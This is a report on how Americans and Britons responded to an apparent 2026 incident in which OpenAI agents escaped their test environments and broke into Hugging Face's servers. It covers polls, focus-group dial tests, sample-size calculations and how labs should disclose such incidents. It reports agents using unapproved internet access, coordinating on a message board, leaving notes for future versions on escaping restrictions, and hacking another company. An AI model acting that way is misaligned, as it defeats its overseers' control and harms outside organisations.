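After reports of AI systems breaking into other organizations' computers, YouGov asked Britons who was most responsible for such incidents. Most (56%) chose the company that built and deployed the AI, while 14% chose individual researchers or engineers, 8% chose government and 7% chose the company whose systems were breached. Another 14% didn't know. Those answers add up to 99%, so the AI itself was apparently not an option. The poll also doesn't show whether people saw a loss of control or carelessness, because people with either view could blame the company.

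### Was it a publicity stunt?

The skeptics' best argument is that a company can gain from advertising how powerful its product is, even in alarming terms. *Suspicion Grows About OpenAI's Tale About Its Rogue Hacker AI* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, who made this argument in the Guardian. In 2019, OpenAI said its GPT-2 model was too dangerous to release, and it later received $1 billion from Microsoft. Thickstun saw a pattern in this: "loudly proclaim how dangerous AI is, and investors will hear how powerful it is."

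The order of events in 2019 doesn't show that the warning brought in the money, but even people who run AI companies think fear can sell. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" after it announced a model so powerful that only selected partners could use it, according to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026).

OpenAI's announcement also looked rather like marketing. OpenAI presented the attack as the start of a partnership with Hugging Face, quoted Hugging Face's chief executive praising the collaboration, and invited security teams to apply for access to its models. Heather Ceylan, head of information security at the software company Box, complained that both companies came out looking great.

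Newton thought the stunt theory was ridiculous. He pointed out that OpenAI had lost control of its models, that they had hacked a partner, that the company had failed to notice for days, and that law enforcement was involved. The order of events strengthens his reply, because Hugging Face published its account and reported a crime before it knew that OpenAI was responsible. If the attack was staged, either Hugging Face misled the police or OpenAI deliberately broke into another company, and either would have been a reckless way to get attention.

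The police report shows that Hugging Face took the attack seriously. It doesn't show that investigators confirmed the companies' account, and the FBI declined to comment, according to Combs (2026), in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*

A weaker version of the theory is more plausible. Hutchins told Straight Arrow that OpenAI's statement was a public relations announcement first and an admission second, but he did not doubt that the break-in had happened. On this view, readers should discount OpenAI's remarks about its models' unprecedented abilities, because OpenAI had a motive to boast. That motive hardly weakens Hugging Face's report that someone's AI got into its servers, so readers should still believe the report.

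OpenAI's admission was only partly a disclosure against its own interest. Booth reports that new safety laws in California and New York did not require it, because they cover only incidents that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. But Hugging Face had already called in forensic specialists, so OpenAI may have expected them to trace the attack. The August reports are harder to explain as advertising, because they describe OpenAI taking a week to discover what its own models had done, which is unlikely to attract customers such as banks or hospitals. However, OpenAI limited the outside investigators to the events of July 7 to 13, so their findings can't rule out problems in other weeks.

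### Who believed it?

Disbelief extended beyond the political right, where David Sacks had attacked the blackmail tests. The Bluesky users who dismissed the Hugging Face attack were on a network popular with liberals. They were replying to Newton's post about a Reuters report that an OpenAI agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape the company's restrictions. One called this "basically a marketing pitch for their models." Newton described many of those who dismiss AI safety concerns as educated people.

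These replies are anecdotes. People who answer a journalist's post usually have strong opinions, and Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, chose which replies to print. He does not report how the people who replied vote. His column shows that some people in a mostly liberal setting rejected the story, but we can't tell from it how common that was among Democrats.

Early news coverage doesn't seem to have given conservatives and liberals opposing versions of the attack. The conservative Washington Examiner reported it without visible suspicion. The headline of Rowe (2026), *OpenAI models autonomously hacked into different AI company*, was close to OpenAI's own account, and the summary repeated the company's expectation that such attacks would become more common. In August, the Examiner reported in *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* that the attack was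 much larger than people had believed. National television networks sounded more alarmed. Wilkins cites a CBS headline with the words "very alarming" and an NBC headline that called the attack "just the start."

The more suspicious articles appeared in the Guardian, a left-leaning newspaper, and on technology sites such as Futurism, where Wilkins writes. This is a small selection, and two articles from one conservative outlet can't represent Fox News or talk radio. Someone would need to compare many outlets over several weeks to know whether their audiences heard different explanations. Klingebiel's account suggests that the early stories were so similar partly because reporters on deadline tend to reuse the framing in a press release.

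Politicians did not immediately split over the attack either. The bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act cited it as an example. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the bill's draft was dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The sponsors already had a bill and used the attack to argue for it, much as Birkland's work on focusing events would predict.

### What happened when people heard the story

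The best evidence of how ordinary conservatives and liberals responded comes from *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), a report by the messaging firm Engagious. It describes two rounds of focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to show how favorably they respond to each passage of a message as they listen. Engagious tested a script that argued for AI safety rules. It began with current problems such as lost jobs and harm to children, moved on to possible catastrophes, and ended with six proposed policies, including government testing of AI systems and a requirement that companies report incidents.

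| | July 28–29 | August 13 and 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Reason to fear a catastrophe | Warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies | The Hugging Face attack |
| Argument about AI's effect on people | It makes them dumber | It is dehumanizing |
| Science fiction | Not openly acknowledged | Script conceded that the danger sounds like Hollywood |
| Liberals' response to the case for catastrophic risk | Fairly convinced | Convinced |
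| Conservatives' response to the case for catastrophic risk | Not convinced | Convinced |

Engagious calls the effect of the Hugging Face story "sizable." Most participants had not heard of the attack, and many were horrified. They compared it to *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*. According to the firm, dangers that had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible. The firm had expected that discussing current problems first would make the larger dangers believable, and had not foreseen needing a real case.

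The story seems to have changed belief and concern more than policy support. Participants in July had already backed all six policies, whether or not they worried about a catastrophe. In August, conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and still preferred specific measures to "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that government would enforce them competently. "Who's regulating the regulators?" one woman asked. Some conservative men worried that rules would bind the United States and not China, though most of these men favored a binding international agreement.

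The July result is puzzling because Republicans generally think better of AI companies than Democrats do. The Washington Times reported that OpenAI's favorability was 12 points higher among Republicans in a poll published in May. If trust in the messenger decided how people responded, the executives' warnings should have persuaded conservatives more. But people can like a company and still doubt its chief executive's predictions. Some conservatives may also have suspected the executives of wanting rules that would hurt their competitors, as Sacks had accused Anthropic of doing.

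### How far to trust the result

The dial tests are a promising lead but weak evidence. Engagious gives neither the number of participants nor their dial scores. Focus groups usually have about ten people each, so a few unusually open-minded conservatives could have produced much of the difference between July and August.

Nobody in August heard the old script, so the tests had no control group. The firm changed at least two other things between the rounds, and either could have helped. It replaced one argument with the argument that AI is dehumanizing, which scored much better. It also admitted that the danger sounds like science fiction, which may have reassured people who would otherwise have dismissed it. The news had changed too. Hugging Face published a detailed technical account on July 29, and OpenAI staff described the agents' message board at a security conference on August 5. Most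 participants hadn't heard of the attack, but those who had could have influenced the others in discussion.

Even if the Hugging Face passage did make the difference, the comparison can't show why, because Engagious removed Musk, Altman and Amodei from the script when it added the attack. Conservatives might have responded to the attack, or they might have been glad to stop hearing from the three executives. Engagious also had a reason to be pleased with its revised script. Haverford College, whose alumni include the firm's founder, describes Engagious as a public policy messaging firm that works for trade associations and advocacy groups. Such a firm wants to find messages that work, although it would serve its clients badly if it fooled itself about which ones do.

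The tests support the modest conclusion that someone can tell this story in a way that alarms both conservatives and liberals, at least when there are no distractions and no politician is telling them what to think. That counts against the idea that conservatives automatically reject news of AI misbehavior. It also fits research by Trippenbach and colleagues, who found that warnings about extinction mobilized people less than more concrete messages did.

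A fairly cheap experiment could confirm the finding. Researchers would give everyone the August script, varying only one passage. Half of the conservatives and half of the liberals, chosen at random, would hear the executives' warnings, and the rest would hear about Hugging Face. Everyone would then say whether an AI catastrophe was plausible, both immediately and a month later. If the Hugging Face story raised the share of conservatives who said yes by 15 percentage points, about 175 people in each of the four groups would give researchers an 80% chance of detecting the increase. A third version, in which an executive told the Hugging Face story, would help show whether the event or the messenger mattered.

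### How many Americans had heard?

No published poll seems to have measured how many Americans knew about the attack, overall or by party. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,559 Americans on July 25–27, days after OpenAI's disclosure, and asked about the pace of AI development and whether AI can make ethical decisions. Its published summary mentions no question about the attack. The remaining evidence comes from the dial tests, in which "most" participants had not heard of the attack, which could mean 55% or 95%. If Engagious had 40 participants in August and 60% had not heard of it, the margin of error would be about 15 points even for a random sample, which this was not.

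Still, the finding is striking because the groups met about a month after the story had been on national television. Unfamiliarity with OpenAI or its products probably doesn't explain it, since 90% of adults in Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) had heard of ChatGPT. Some people may have seen a headline about a rogue OpenAI model without connecting it to Hugging Face, a name few people outside the industry would recognize. A good poll would therefore describe the event instead of naming the victim. It would also ask about an invented incident, to estimate how many people say they have heard of things that never happened.

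Low awareness of the attack limits how much it could have changed national opinion by itself. If a third of adults had heard of it, and it made a belief 12 percentage points more common among them, the national figure would rise by only 4 points, about the margin of error for a change between two ordinary polls. The gap between the parties could have grown even if both responded to the story in the same way, if Democrats had been twice as likely as Republicans to hear it.

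## Did opinion move after the incidents of 2026, and did the parties move together?

Between 2023 and September 2026, liberals became much more worried that AI would end humanity, while conservatives were about as worried at the end of that period as at the start. But a gap between Democrats and Republicans had begun to open months before July 21, 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Several other events that fall could also have widened the gap.

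### The polls of 2026

The table lists national polls by interview date, though the dates shown for Quinnipiac are publication dates. It includes a June survey from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), which argues for safety rules, and two rounds of an Annenberg Public Policy Center panel, which interviewed mostly the same people both times. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Pollster | Interviews | July 21 | Answer counted | All | Democrats | Republicans |
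|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg | Feb. 17–Mar. 20 | Before | AI's impact on the US will be negative | 42% | 45% | 38% |
| YouGov | Feb. 18–Mar. 1 | Before | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 41% | 46% | 37% |
| Quinnipiac | Mar. 30 | Before | AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55% | — | — |
| YouGov | Mar. 31–Apr. 2 | Before | AI's effects on society will be negative | 46% | 51% | 41% |
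| AI Policy Institute | June 10–11 | Before | More concerned than excited about AI | 56% | 61% | 52% |
| Annenberg | June 16–July 19 | Before | AI's impact on the US will be negative | 39% | 41% | 36% |
| Pew Research Center | June 22–28 | Before | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 52% | — | — |
| YouGov | July 25–27 | After | AI is advancing too quickly | 63% | 68% | 56% |
| AP-NORC | September | After | AI is developing too fast | 64% | 76% | 54% |
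| YouGov | Sept. 18–21 | After | AI's risks are very serious | — | 53% | 29% |
| Quinnipiac | Sept. 30 | After | AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 53% | — | — |

Reading down a column is misleading because almost every row uses a different question. For example, 45% of Americans told YouGov (2026) in the spring that they were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race. In early June, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, according to *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026). In September, 73% told Quinnipiac they were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Calling extinction likely is a much stronger statement than being somewhat concerned about a possible threat, so the June and September figures don't show that fear nearly tripled over the summer.

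Quinnipiac's question about daily life is more useful because the pollster asked it before and after the attack. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, before anyone had heard of the attack. In September it was 53%, which Quinnipiac described as little changed.

However, this question isn't very sensitive to the attack's effect. A woman who reads about Hugging Face might decide that AI could cause a catastrophe in 20 years and still expect it to help her write emails next week. Quinnipiac's question about human survival is more relevant, but without an earlier reading it can't show a change. The same is true of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which found in September that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

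Annenberg's panel provides a good baseline because its last interviews ended two days before OpenAI's disclosure. Between the first and second rounds, respondents hardly changed their views on how AI would affect the country or whether government had done enough to regulate it. Only opposition to new data centers nearby clearly changed, rising from 49% to 61%. It rose by 12 points among Democrats, from 57% to 69%, and by 15 among Republicans, from 39% to 54%. The parties moved together on this AI issue, but the change had nothing to do with a model misbehaving.

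Gallup also found that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. Its article doesn't say when in 2026 the interviews took place, so the rise can't be used as evidence that the attack did or didn't change opinion.

### Liberals and conservatives since 2023

The share of liberals who worry that AI will end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The share of conservatives who worry about this was slightly higher than that of liberals in 2023, but it barely changed over the same period, from 45% to 44%.

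Liberals and conservatives diverged, and chance is unlikely to explain it. If each survey included 300 liberals and 350 conservatives, which would be typical for a poll of about 1,100 people, the margin of error after weighting would be about 10 points for the change among liberals and 14 points for the change in the gap between the two groups. Opinion among liberals actually changed by 19 points, and the gap changed by 20.

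Conservatives' concern fell by only one point, which is not clear evidence of a backlash. The margin of error is roughly 10 points, so their concern might have risen or fallen by several points. Concern among liberals could also have risen without anyone's opinion of AI changing, if moderates who feared AI began to call themselves liberal. These changes in label probably account for only a small part of the 19-point rise.

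Americans seem to have become less afraid of AI for a year or two and then more afraid again, which a comparison of two dates also misses. YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) put concern about human extinction among all adults at 46% in April 2023. In later YouGov surveys it was 43% in November 2023, 37% in March 2025, 43% in June 2025 and 45% in spring 2026. Gallup's measure of harm similarly fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025 and then rose to 39%.

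Conservatives may have followed this path too. If their concern fell to 36% in early 2025, the 44% in September 2026 was a recovery of 8 points, and both groups had grown more worried since 2025, liberals more so. If their concern instead stayed at about 45% for all three years, they didn't respond to anything that happened in that time. These are quite different accounts of how conservatives react to news about AI, and the figures from the two dates are consistent with both.

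Pew Research Center (2026) found even less change among the public as a whole. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life was 52% in both August 2023 and June 2026. It had risen from 38% between December 2022 and August 2023, in the first months after the release of ChatGPT, when millions of people were trying a chatbot for the first time. No incident like the one at Hugging Face had happened by then, so opinion about AI can evidently move a long way without one.

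### The gap before July

In late 2025, the parties hardly differed. YouGov found in August that 43% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans expected AI's effects on society to be negative, and in the University of Wisconsin's October survey, almost equal shares of each party rated AI as highly risky. Clearer Thinking, a group that studies how people think, also found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern about AI, but its study had only about 400 participants and could easily have missed a gap of several points.

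By the following spring, Democrats were more negative about AI than Republicans, by 7 to 10 points in four polls from three organizations between February and June 2026. The best comparison comes from YouGov, which repeated its question about AI's effects on society. In the survey that ended on April 2, 51% of Democrats and 41% of Republicans gave a negative answer. The previous August, Republicans had been more negative by 2 points. The margin of error for that 12-point change is about 14 points, so this pair of surveys is weak evidence on its own, but the other three polls also found Democrats more negative.

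In February, YouGov also asked about "a technology" causing the end of the human race, without naming AI. 46% of Democrats were concerned, compared with 37% of Republicans. Some Democrats may have been thinking of nuclear weapons, but the result suggests that the parties already differed about this kind of danger five months before the attack.

The gap between the parties seems to have been larger by September. In YouGov's survey of July 25–27, Democrats were 12 points more likely than Republicans to say that AI was advancing too quickly. On a similar AP-NORC question in September, the gap was 22 points. The national totals were almost identical, at 63% and 64%, because Democrats had become more worried and Republicans slightly less. However, the 10-point difference between the two gaps is only about as large as its margin of error. The questions also differed. About 11% of YouGov's respondents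 chose none of its three answers about speed, whereas nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose an answer.

The widest gap is in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), in which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. This could exaggerate the disagreement, because it counts only people who chose "very serious," and many Republicans might have thought the risks somewhat serious.

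A good part of the increase in concern among liberals probably came after April 2026. In the early April survey of all adults, 45% were concerned about extinction, which is within the range YouGov had recorded in 2023. If liberals are 30% of the population, a 19-point rise among them would raise the national figure by nearly 6 points. If they had already reached 61% by early April, everyone else would have had to become about 8 points less worried to offset that rise.

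So a modest gap between the parties probably opened in the winter of 2025–26 and had grown by September. YouGov found a 12-point gap in late July, compared with the 7 to 10 points pollsters had found in the spring, which doesn't suggest that the attack suddenly divided the parties. This is weak evidence, because the questions differed and many people had probably not yet heard of the attack.

### What else could have moved opinion?

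Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that in September, leaders of the companies building the most advanced AI called for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. President Trump opposed slowing down because he feared that China would gain an advantage. Polls taken since then reflect the combined effects of the attack, the executives' warnings and Trump's reply. For example, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a poll, taken after warnings from the industry, in which about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk, but it is unknown how many would have given the same answer a month earlier.

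YouGov's figures show no sign that the executives' call persuaded conservatives more than liberals, even though Republicans trust technology companies more than Democrats do. People could have taken the call as evidence, much like an admission that goes against the speaker's own interests.

Trump's response may help explain why. His opposition could have canceled out whatever Republicans learned from the attack and the warnings, as in the experiment by Tappin, Berinsky and Rand. Democrats who dislike Trump might have treated his opposition as a reason to worry more. The parties would then move apart even though both accepted the same facts about Hugging Face.

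Trump's opposition can explain only part of the differences between the parties. His argument was about China, and a Republican can agree with him while still thinking that AI might end humanity, so his opposition explains the gap over whether AI is developing too fast better than it explains the gap over extinction. It also can't explain differences that pollsters had already found in February. Fortune reported that few Americans thought either party had an advantage in handling AI, so the parties' positions were apparently not very clear to voters, even if Trump's was.

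The midterm campaign made AI more political in other ways. Data centers were an issue in several major races, and Democrats and Republicans worry about different consequences of AI. In Annenberg's early summer round, 58% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expected AI to harm the environment, while 66% and 50% expected it to harm jobs. Worry about one effect of AI can spread to others: in the electricity experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, bad news about AI's energy use also made people more pessimistic about its effect on humanity. Liberals who heard a lot about power plants and water use might have become more willing to believe bad news about AI in general.

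But opposition to data centers rose slightly more among Republicans than among Democrats. If that opposition had been making people more afraid of extinction, Republicans should have become more afraid too.

Concern about jobs is more likely to explain why Americans' views of AI have become more negative overall than why the parties differ. In Quinnipiac University polls, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Pew Research Center asked about the next 20 years and found a smaller rise, from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026. Both increases came before the attack.

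Some of the rise in worry also had nothing to do with American parties. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing concern in Britain during the same week of warnings in September, although Britain had no midterm campaign and no party led by Trump. The warnings, the attack or more capable AI could explain the British result, but that result doesn't explain why American liberals and conservatives moved apart.

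### How many people would a poll need?

Suppose researchers want to know whether concern rose nationally from 43% to 48% after an incident. They interview a new random sample before and after it, with n people in each wave. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, the standard error must be about 2.8 times smaller than 5 points, so

n = (2.8 / 0.05)² × (0.43 × 0.57 + 0.48 × 0.52) ≈ 1,550

The products in the second set of parentheses measure how much yes-or-no answers vary at 43% and at 48%. Many national polls are about this large.

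Comparing the parties requires a much larger sample. Detecting a 5-point difference between their changes takes about 3,100 people per party in each wave, by the same calculation as for an experiment comparing the parties' responses to a report. If each party makes up two-fifths of the sample, each wave needs about 7,800 people, several times the size of an ordinary poll.

Even these figures are too low for a real survey. Pollsters weight responses so that groups who rarely respond, such as young men, count for their proper share of the population. Weighting makes a sample less informative than its size suggests, and the design effect measures by how much. Annenberg's design effect was 1.67, so its 1,320 respondents were about as informative as a simple random sample of 790. With the same design effect, each wave would need about 5,200 people per party, or some 13,000 people in total.

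A panel can detect the same change in opinion with fewer people than two separate polls. In separate polls, some of the apparent change comes from interviewing different people. A panel removes much of this noise by comparing each person's two answers. If r is the correlation between people's first and second answers, a panel needs about (1 − r) times as many people as each separate poll. In Annenberg's panel, r was 0.64 for the question about AI's impact on the country, which suggests that a panel would need only 36% as many.

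That is too optimistic for a yes-or-no measure, such as whether someone expects a negative impact. Annenberg's question had five main answers, and reducing them to two makes people look less consistent, because someone who moves one step, from "equal" to "somewhat negative," counts as having changed sides. For the share expecting a negative impact, Annenberg's margin of error was about 4.8 points when researchers compared the two full samples and 3.7 when they compared the same people's answers in both surveys. The number of people needed scales with the square of that margin, so a panel needs about 0.6 times as many people, or (3.7 / 4.8)², for the same precision. The table uses that figure.

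| Change to detect | Separate random samples | Separate samples, design effect 1.67 | Panel, design effect 1.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National rise from 43% to 48% | 1,550 per wave | 2,600 per wave | 1,550, interviewed twice |
| 5-point difference between the parties' changes | 3,100 per party per wave | 5,200 per party per wave | 3,100 per party, interviewed twice |

No poll in the first table comes near the numbers in the bottom row. Two polls the size of AP-NORC's, with about 860 people from each party and Annenberg's design effect, could reliably detect a difference between the parties' changes only if it was about 12 points or more. They would detect a large divergence like the one in YouGov's data but would usually miss a 5-point difference in either direction. So the parties may have moved apart by several points even when a pollster finds that they moved together after an incident.

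The Annenberg panel could provide better evidence if researchers interview the same people again. It kept 93% of its members between the first two rounds, and all of them had given their views before OpenAI's disclosure. A third round could reliably detect a national change of about 5 points since early summer. But the panel has only 643 Democrats and 515 Republicans, so the parties' changes would still have to differ by around 12 points for it to reliably detect the difference.

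A third round would also have to separate the attack's effect from the effects of everything else that happened after July. Researchers could take people who gave the same answers in early summer and compare those who say they have heard of the attack with those who say they haven't. This would be better than an ordinary poll, in which people who follow AI news may have been more worried from the start. But people who follow the news also heard more about the executives, Trump and data centers.

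Different timing might have helped more than a larger sample. Annenberg conducted its summer interviews in two batches, from June 16 to 28 and from July 7 to 19. If the second batch had started a week later, researchers could have compared people interviewed just before July 21 with people interviewed just after it, as Onishi did with the Partygate video. Hardly anything else that might have moved opinion would have changed in those few days.

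### Does belief in the danger affect policy?

Support for safety rules was already so high that the attack could have raised it only a little, even if it did convince people that AI is dangerous. In June, 86% of voters told the AI Policy Institute that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 84% wanted Congress to address the risk of losing control of AI. In YouGov's spring survey, 75% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI. A Quinnipiac University poll in September found that 86% supported independent safety standards and 91% thought it was important for the country to establish guardrails. In the same poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down.

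Support for particular safety measures also doesn't depend much on party. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans wanted the off switch. More Republicans than Democrats supported testing the most capable models for risks to national security (65% to 56%). The off-switch figures are probably inflated, because the question asked people to agree or disagree with a statement that sounds like common sense. But when the institute had voters choose between mandatory safety standards and no regulation, and gave the objections to each, 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans chose standards.

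The parties look much further apart on a different question. In Annenberg's early summer round, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Respondents had to judge a government run by a Republican president as well as give a view on regulation. A Republican who wants an off switch may still hesitate to say that the Trump administration has failed. Polling from the same month could therefore provide good evidence that AI safety is bipartisan or that it is polarized, depending on the question.

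Broad support for a policy doesn't give politicians much reason to act if few voters consider the issue a priority. In a July poll by the news outlet Puck (2026), 2% of voters named AI as the country's biggest issue and another 2% named it second, while 45% named the cost of living first or second. Jain's June survey of 3,008 registered voters found that 6% ranked AI among their top two issues, even though 27% thought it would probably drive humanity extinct.

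Jain's figures also show that voters who thought AI would probably end humanity were hardly more likely than other voters to rank it among their top issues. Of all voters, 25% thought extinction likely but did not rank AI, and about 2% thought it likely and did. So roughly 7% of those who expected extinction ranked AI, compared with between 5% and 6% of everyone else. Some may not have thought much about their survey answer. Others may believe it but doubt that any politician can do anything about the risk.

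If an incident persuaded another 10% of voters that extinction was likely, and they ranked AI as a priority at the same rate as people who already thought so, the share of voters with AI among their top two issues would rise by about 0.2 percentage points.

People who change their minds because of a real event might behave differently. Jain's colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would make voters care, and Jain compared AI with abortion, where polls taken before the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade had not shown how strongly voters would react. The attack on Hugging Face doesn't seem to have been that kind of crisis, since even afterward very few people named AI as the country's top problem in Gallup's monthly survey or gave it as a reason for their midterm vote.

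## How should labs and evaluators report an incident?

An organization that discovers AI misbehavior must decide who announces it, when, in what words, and whether to recommend a policy at the same time. Researchers don't seem to have tested these choices on AI incidents, so the best evidence comes from confessions by politicians and companies, corrections of climate misinformation, and tornado warnings. The table gives a recommendation for each choice and rates the evidence for it.

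| Choice | Recommendation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Who confirms the facts | The victim and an outside investigator, each in their own words | Plausible in theory, untested for AI |
| Whether to recruit politicians | Not from one party alone | Mixed |
| When to speak | Before anyone else does, with a date for the next update | Fairly good for people and companies, weaker when the public suspects a motive |
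| What to say | Test or field, how often, what prompted it, who was harmed, what is unknown | Some support for giving probabilities; the rest is mostly common sense |
| How loudly to warn | No louder than the evidence justifies | Mixed |
| Whether to recommend policy | In a separate document | Suggestive |

### Who should speak?

A lab's admission is hard to interpret because it can embarrass the lab and promote its product at the same time. When a lab says "Our model broke into another company," the public learns that the lab lost control, and customers learn that the model is a very good hacker. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), when labs warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up development, critics hear either hypocrisy or marketing. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) similarly argues that a frightening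 story in a system card, which companies publish voluntarily, can work as free advertising. OpenAI's first statement about the Hugging Face breach mixed the two messages. The company said one of its models had caused the breach, but also argued that such models could help security teams find weaknesses before attackers do, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

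A lab can make its admission more convincing by including unflattering facts. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a lab's models attack other companies without instructions. The lab then announces an impressive break-in. If that announcement is twice as likely when the claim is true as when the lab is exaggerating an ordinary test, the reader's belief rises to 46%. Now suppose the lab adds that its staff overlooked warnings for weeks. Companies rarely publish such failures, but inventing them is rarer still, so the fuller announcement might be ten times as likely if the claim is true. In that case, the same reader's belief rises from 30% to 81%.

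OpenAI's August report included facts of this kind. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) gives the dates. One team noticed an agent using a message board and unapproved internet access in late May, another found related activity on June 27, and an outage set off a security response on July 5. The attack on Hugging Face came on July 11. These dates don't help OpenAI sell the model, so including them makes the rest of the account easier to believe.

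Victims are good messengers because they have no reason to advertise the attacker's abilities. Hugging Face was especially credible because it published its account before it knew whose models were responsible. It sounded less independent after its chief executive praised OpenAI's collaboration. Victims that want the public to believe them should keep publishing their own accounts. But a victim sees only its own servers, so Hugging Face could show that something had broken in but not why.

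Outside investigators can look inside the lab. In the model of two readers who trust a company to different degrees, an outside check roughly halved the gap between them if it reassured the distrustful reader more. That depends on how independent the investigators are. In the investigation that Jackson and Ford describe, OpenAI decided who would investigate and what they would see. Three researchers had six days to examine well over a thousand long transcripts and more than a million message-board entries. They had to do much of the analysis with OpenAI's model Sol, which had taken part in the activity, and they could not examine the unreleased model behind 95% of the agents. They got much fuller data only near the end, and it greatly changed their understanding of what had happened.

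The investigators disclosed many of these limits, but someone who distrusts OpenAI could still reasonably discount their findings. An outside report should therefore say near the top who chose the investigators, what they could not examine, and whether the lab could change the text.

### Do party messengers help?

An evaluator worried about polarized trust might look for a messenger from the party that is harder to convince. The political scientists Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs tested this idea on climate change and describe the results in The Monkey Cage's *Pruitt's EPA denies climate science. Republicans can correct him. Will they?* (2018). In two online experiments, with 970 and 1,338 participants, everyone read an article about a Republican politician who disputed the scientific consensus. Some then read a correction from scientists, Democratic politicians or Republican politicians.

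Republicans and independents were most likely to accept the correction when it came from Republicans. It especially increased how serious they thought climate change was, by as much as 15% more than a correction from scientists did. Even Democrats agreed with climate science more after a Republican's correction than after a Democrat's. Benegal and Scruggs suggest that a Republican who accepts the consensus is persuasive because few Republicans take that position and it could hurt them politically. Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina, lost his 2010 primary after calling for action on climate change. A politician who takes that risk probably believes what he is saying, and the same reasoning applies to a disclosure against interest.

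This evidence is useful but thin. Only about a fifth of the people in the larger experiment were Republicans, so fewer than 70 of them read each version. *The limited effects of partisan and consensus messaging in correcting science misperceptions* (2021) reports a later, less encouraging experiment on corrections about COVID-19, climate change and vaccines. Corrections that cited a scientific consensus and were endorsed by the reader's own party reduced false beliefs no more than plain corrections did. Readers found the same corrections less credible when the other party endorsed them, and those versions may have backfired.

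For AI, the risk of choosing the wrong party looks larger than the benefit of choosing the right one. Neither party has a settled position on whether models are dangerous, so a Republican who says they are gives up less than Inglis did and sends a weaker signal. A Republican who calls for a slowdown now has to contradict President Trump. That is politically riskier and so more informative, but it is a statement about policy, not about what a model did. A party messenger may also be unnecessary, since conservatives in the dial tests found the danger plausible after hearing a script that described the attack. The cautious course is to give politicians from both parties the same facts on the same day and let them speak for themselves.

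### When should a lab speak?

Psychologists and public relations researchers call it "stealing thunder" when someone reveals their own bad news before anyone else does. Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues (2024), in *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder*, combined six experiments with 1,573 participants. In each, participants learned that a politician or doctor named Brian had done something wrong, such as accepting a prohibited donation. They heard it either from Brian or from someone else.

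People trusted Brian more when he confessed. In the main experiment, students rated his trustworthiness at 3.8 on a nine-point scale when a committee exposed him and 4.8 when he confessed first. Across all six experiments, confessing had a correlation of 0.13 with trustworthiness, 0.09 with credibility and 0.08 with expertise. A correlation of zero would mean no effect, and researchers usually call 0.1 small.

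People trusted Brian even more if he explained why he was confessing or how he had found the problem. In the main experiment, either explanation raised his trustworthiness rating to about 5.7. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues report a correlation of 0.13 for this additional gain too, but their test statistics imply that it was only about half as large as the gain from confessing. Giving both explanations worked no better than giving one.

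In the first days after an incident, a lab knows little and may get things wrong. Even the outside investigators greatly revised their view of the agents' aims near the end of their visit. A lab that doesn't yet know why its models did something can still say how it discovered the problem and why it is reporting it. It may also need to withhold some details. OpenAI's models got out through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, and publishing the method before anyone had fixed the flaw would have helped criminals.

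The research has limits that matter for AI companies:

- **Suspicion.** In an experiment by Lee (2016), in *Weathering the crisis*, the benefit of speaking first disappeared when people were aware that the organization was trying to persuade them.
- **Reputation.** *Softening the blow* (2013) found that speaking first considerably reduced the damage for companies with a poor reputation and made no difference for companies with a good one.
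- **Type of crisis.** In *An experimental study into the effects of self-disclosure*, speaking first helped a brand after a moral failure but not after a harmful product defect.
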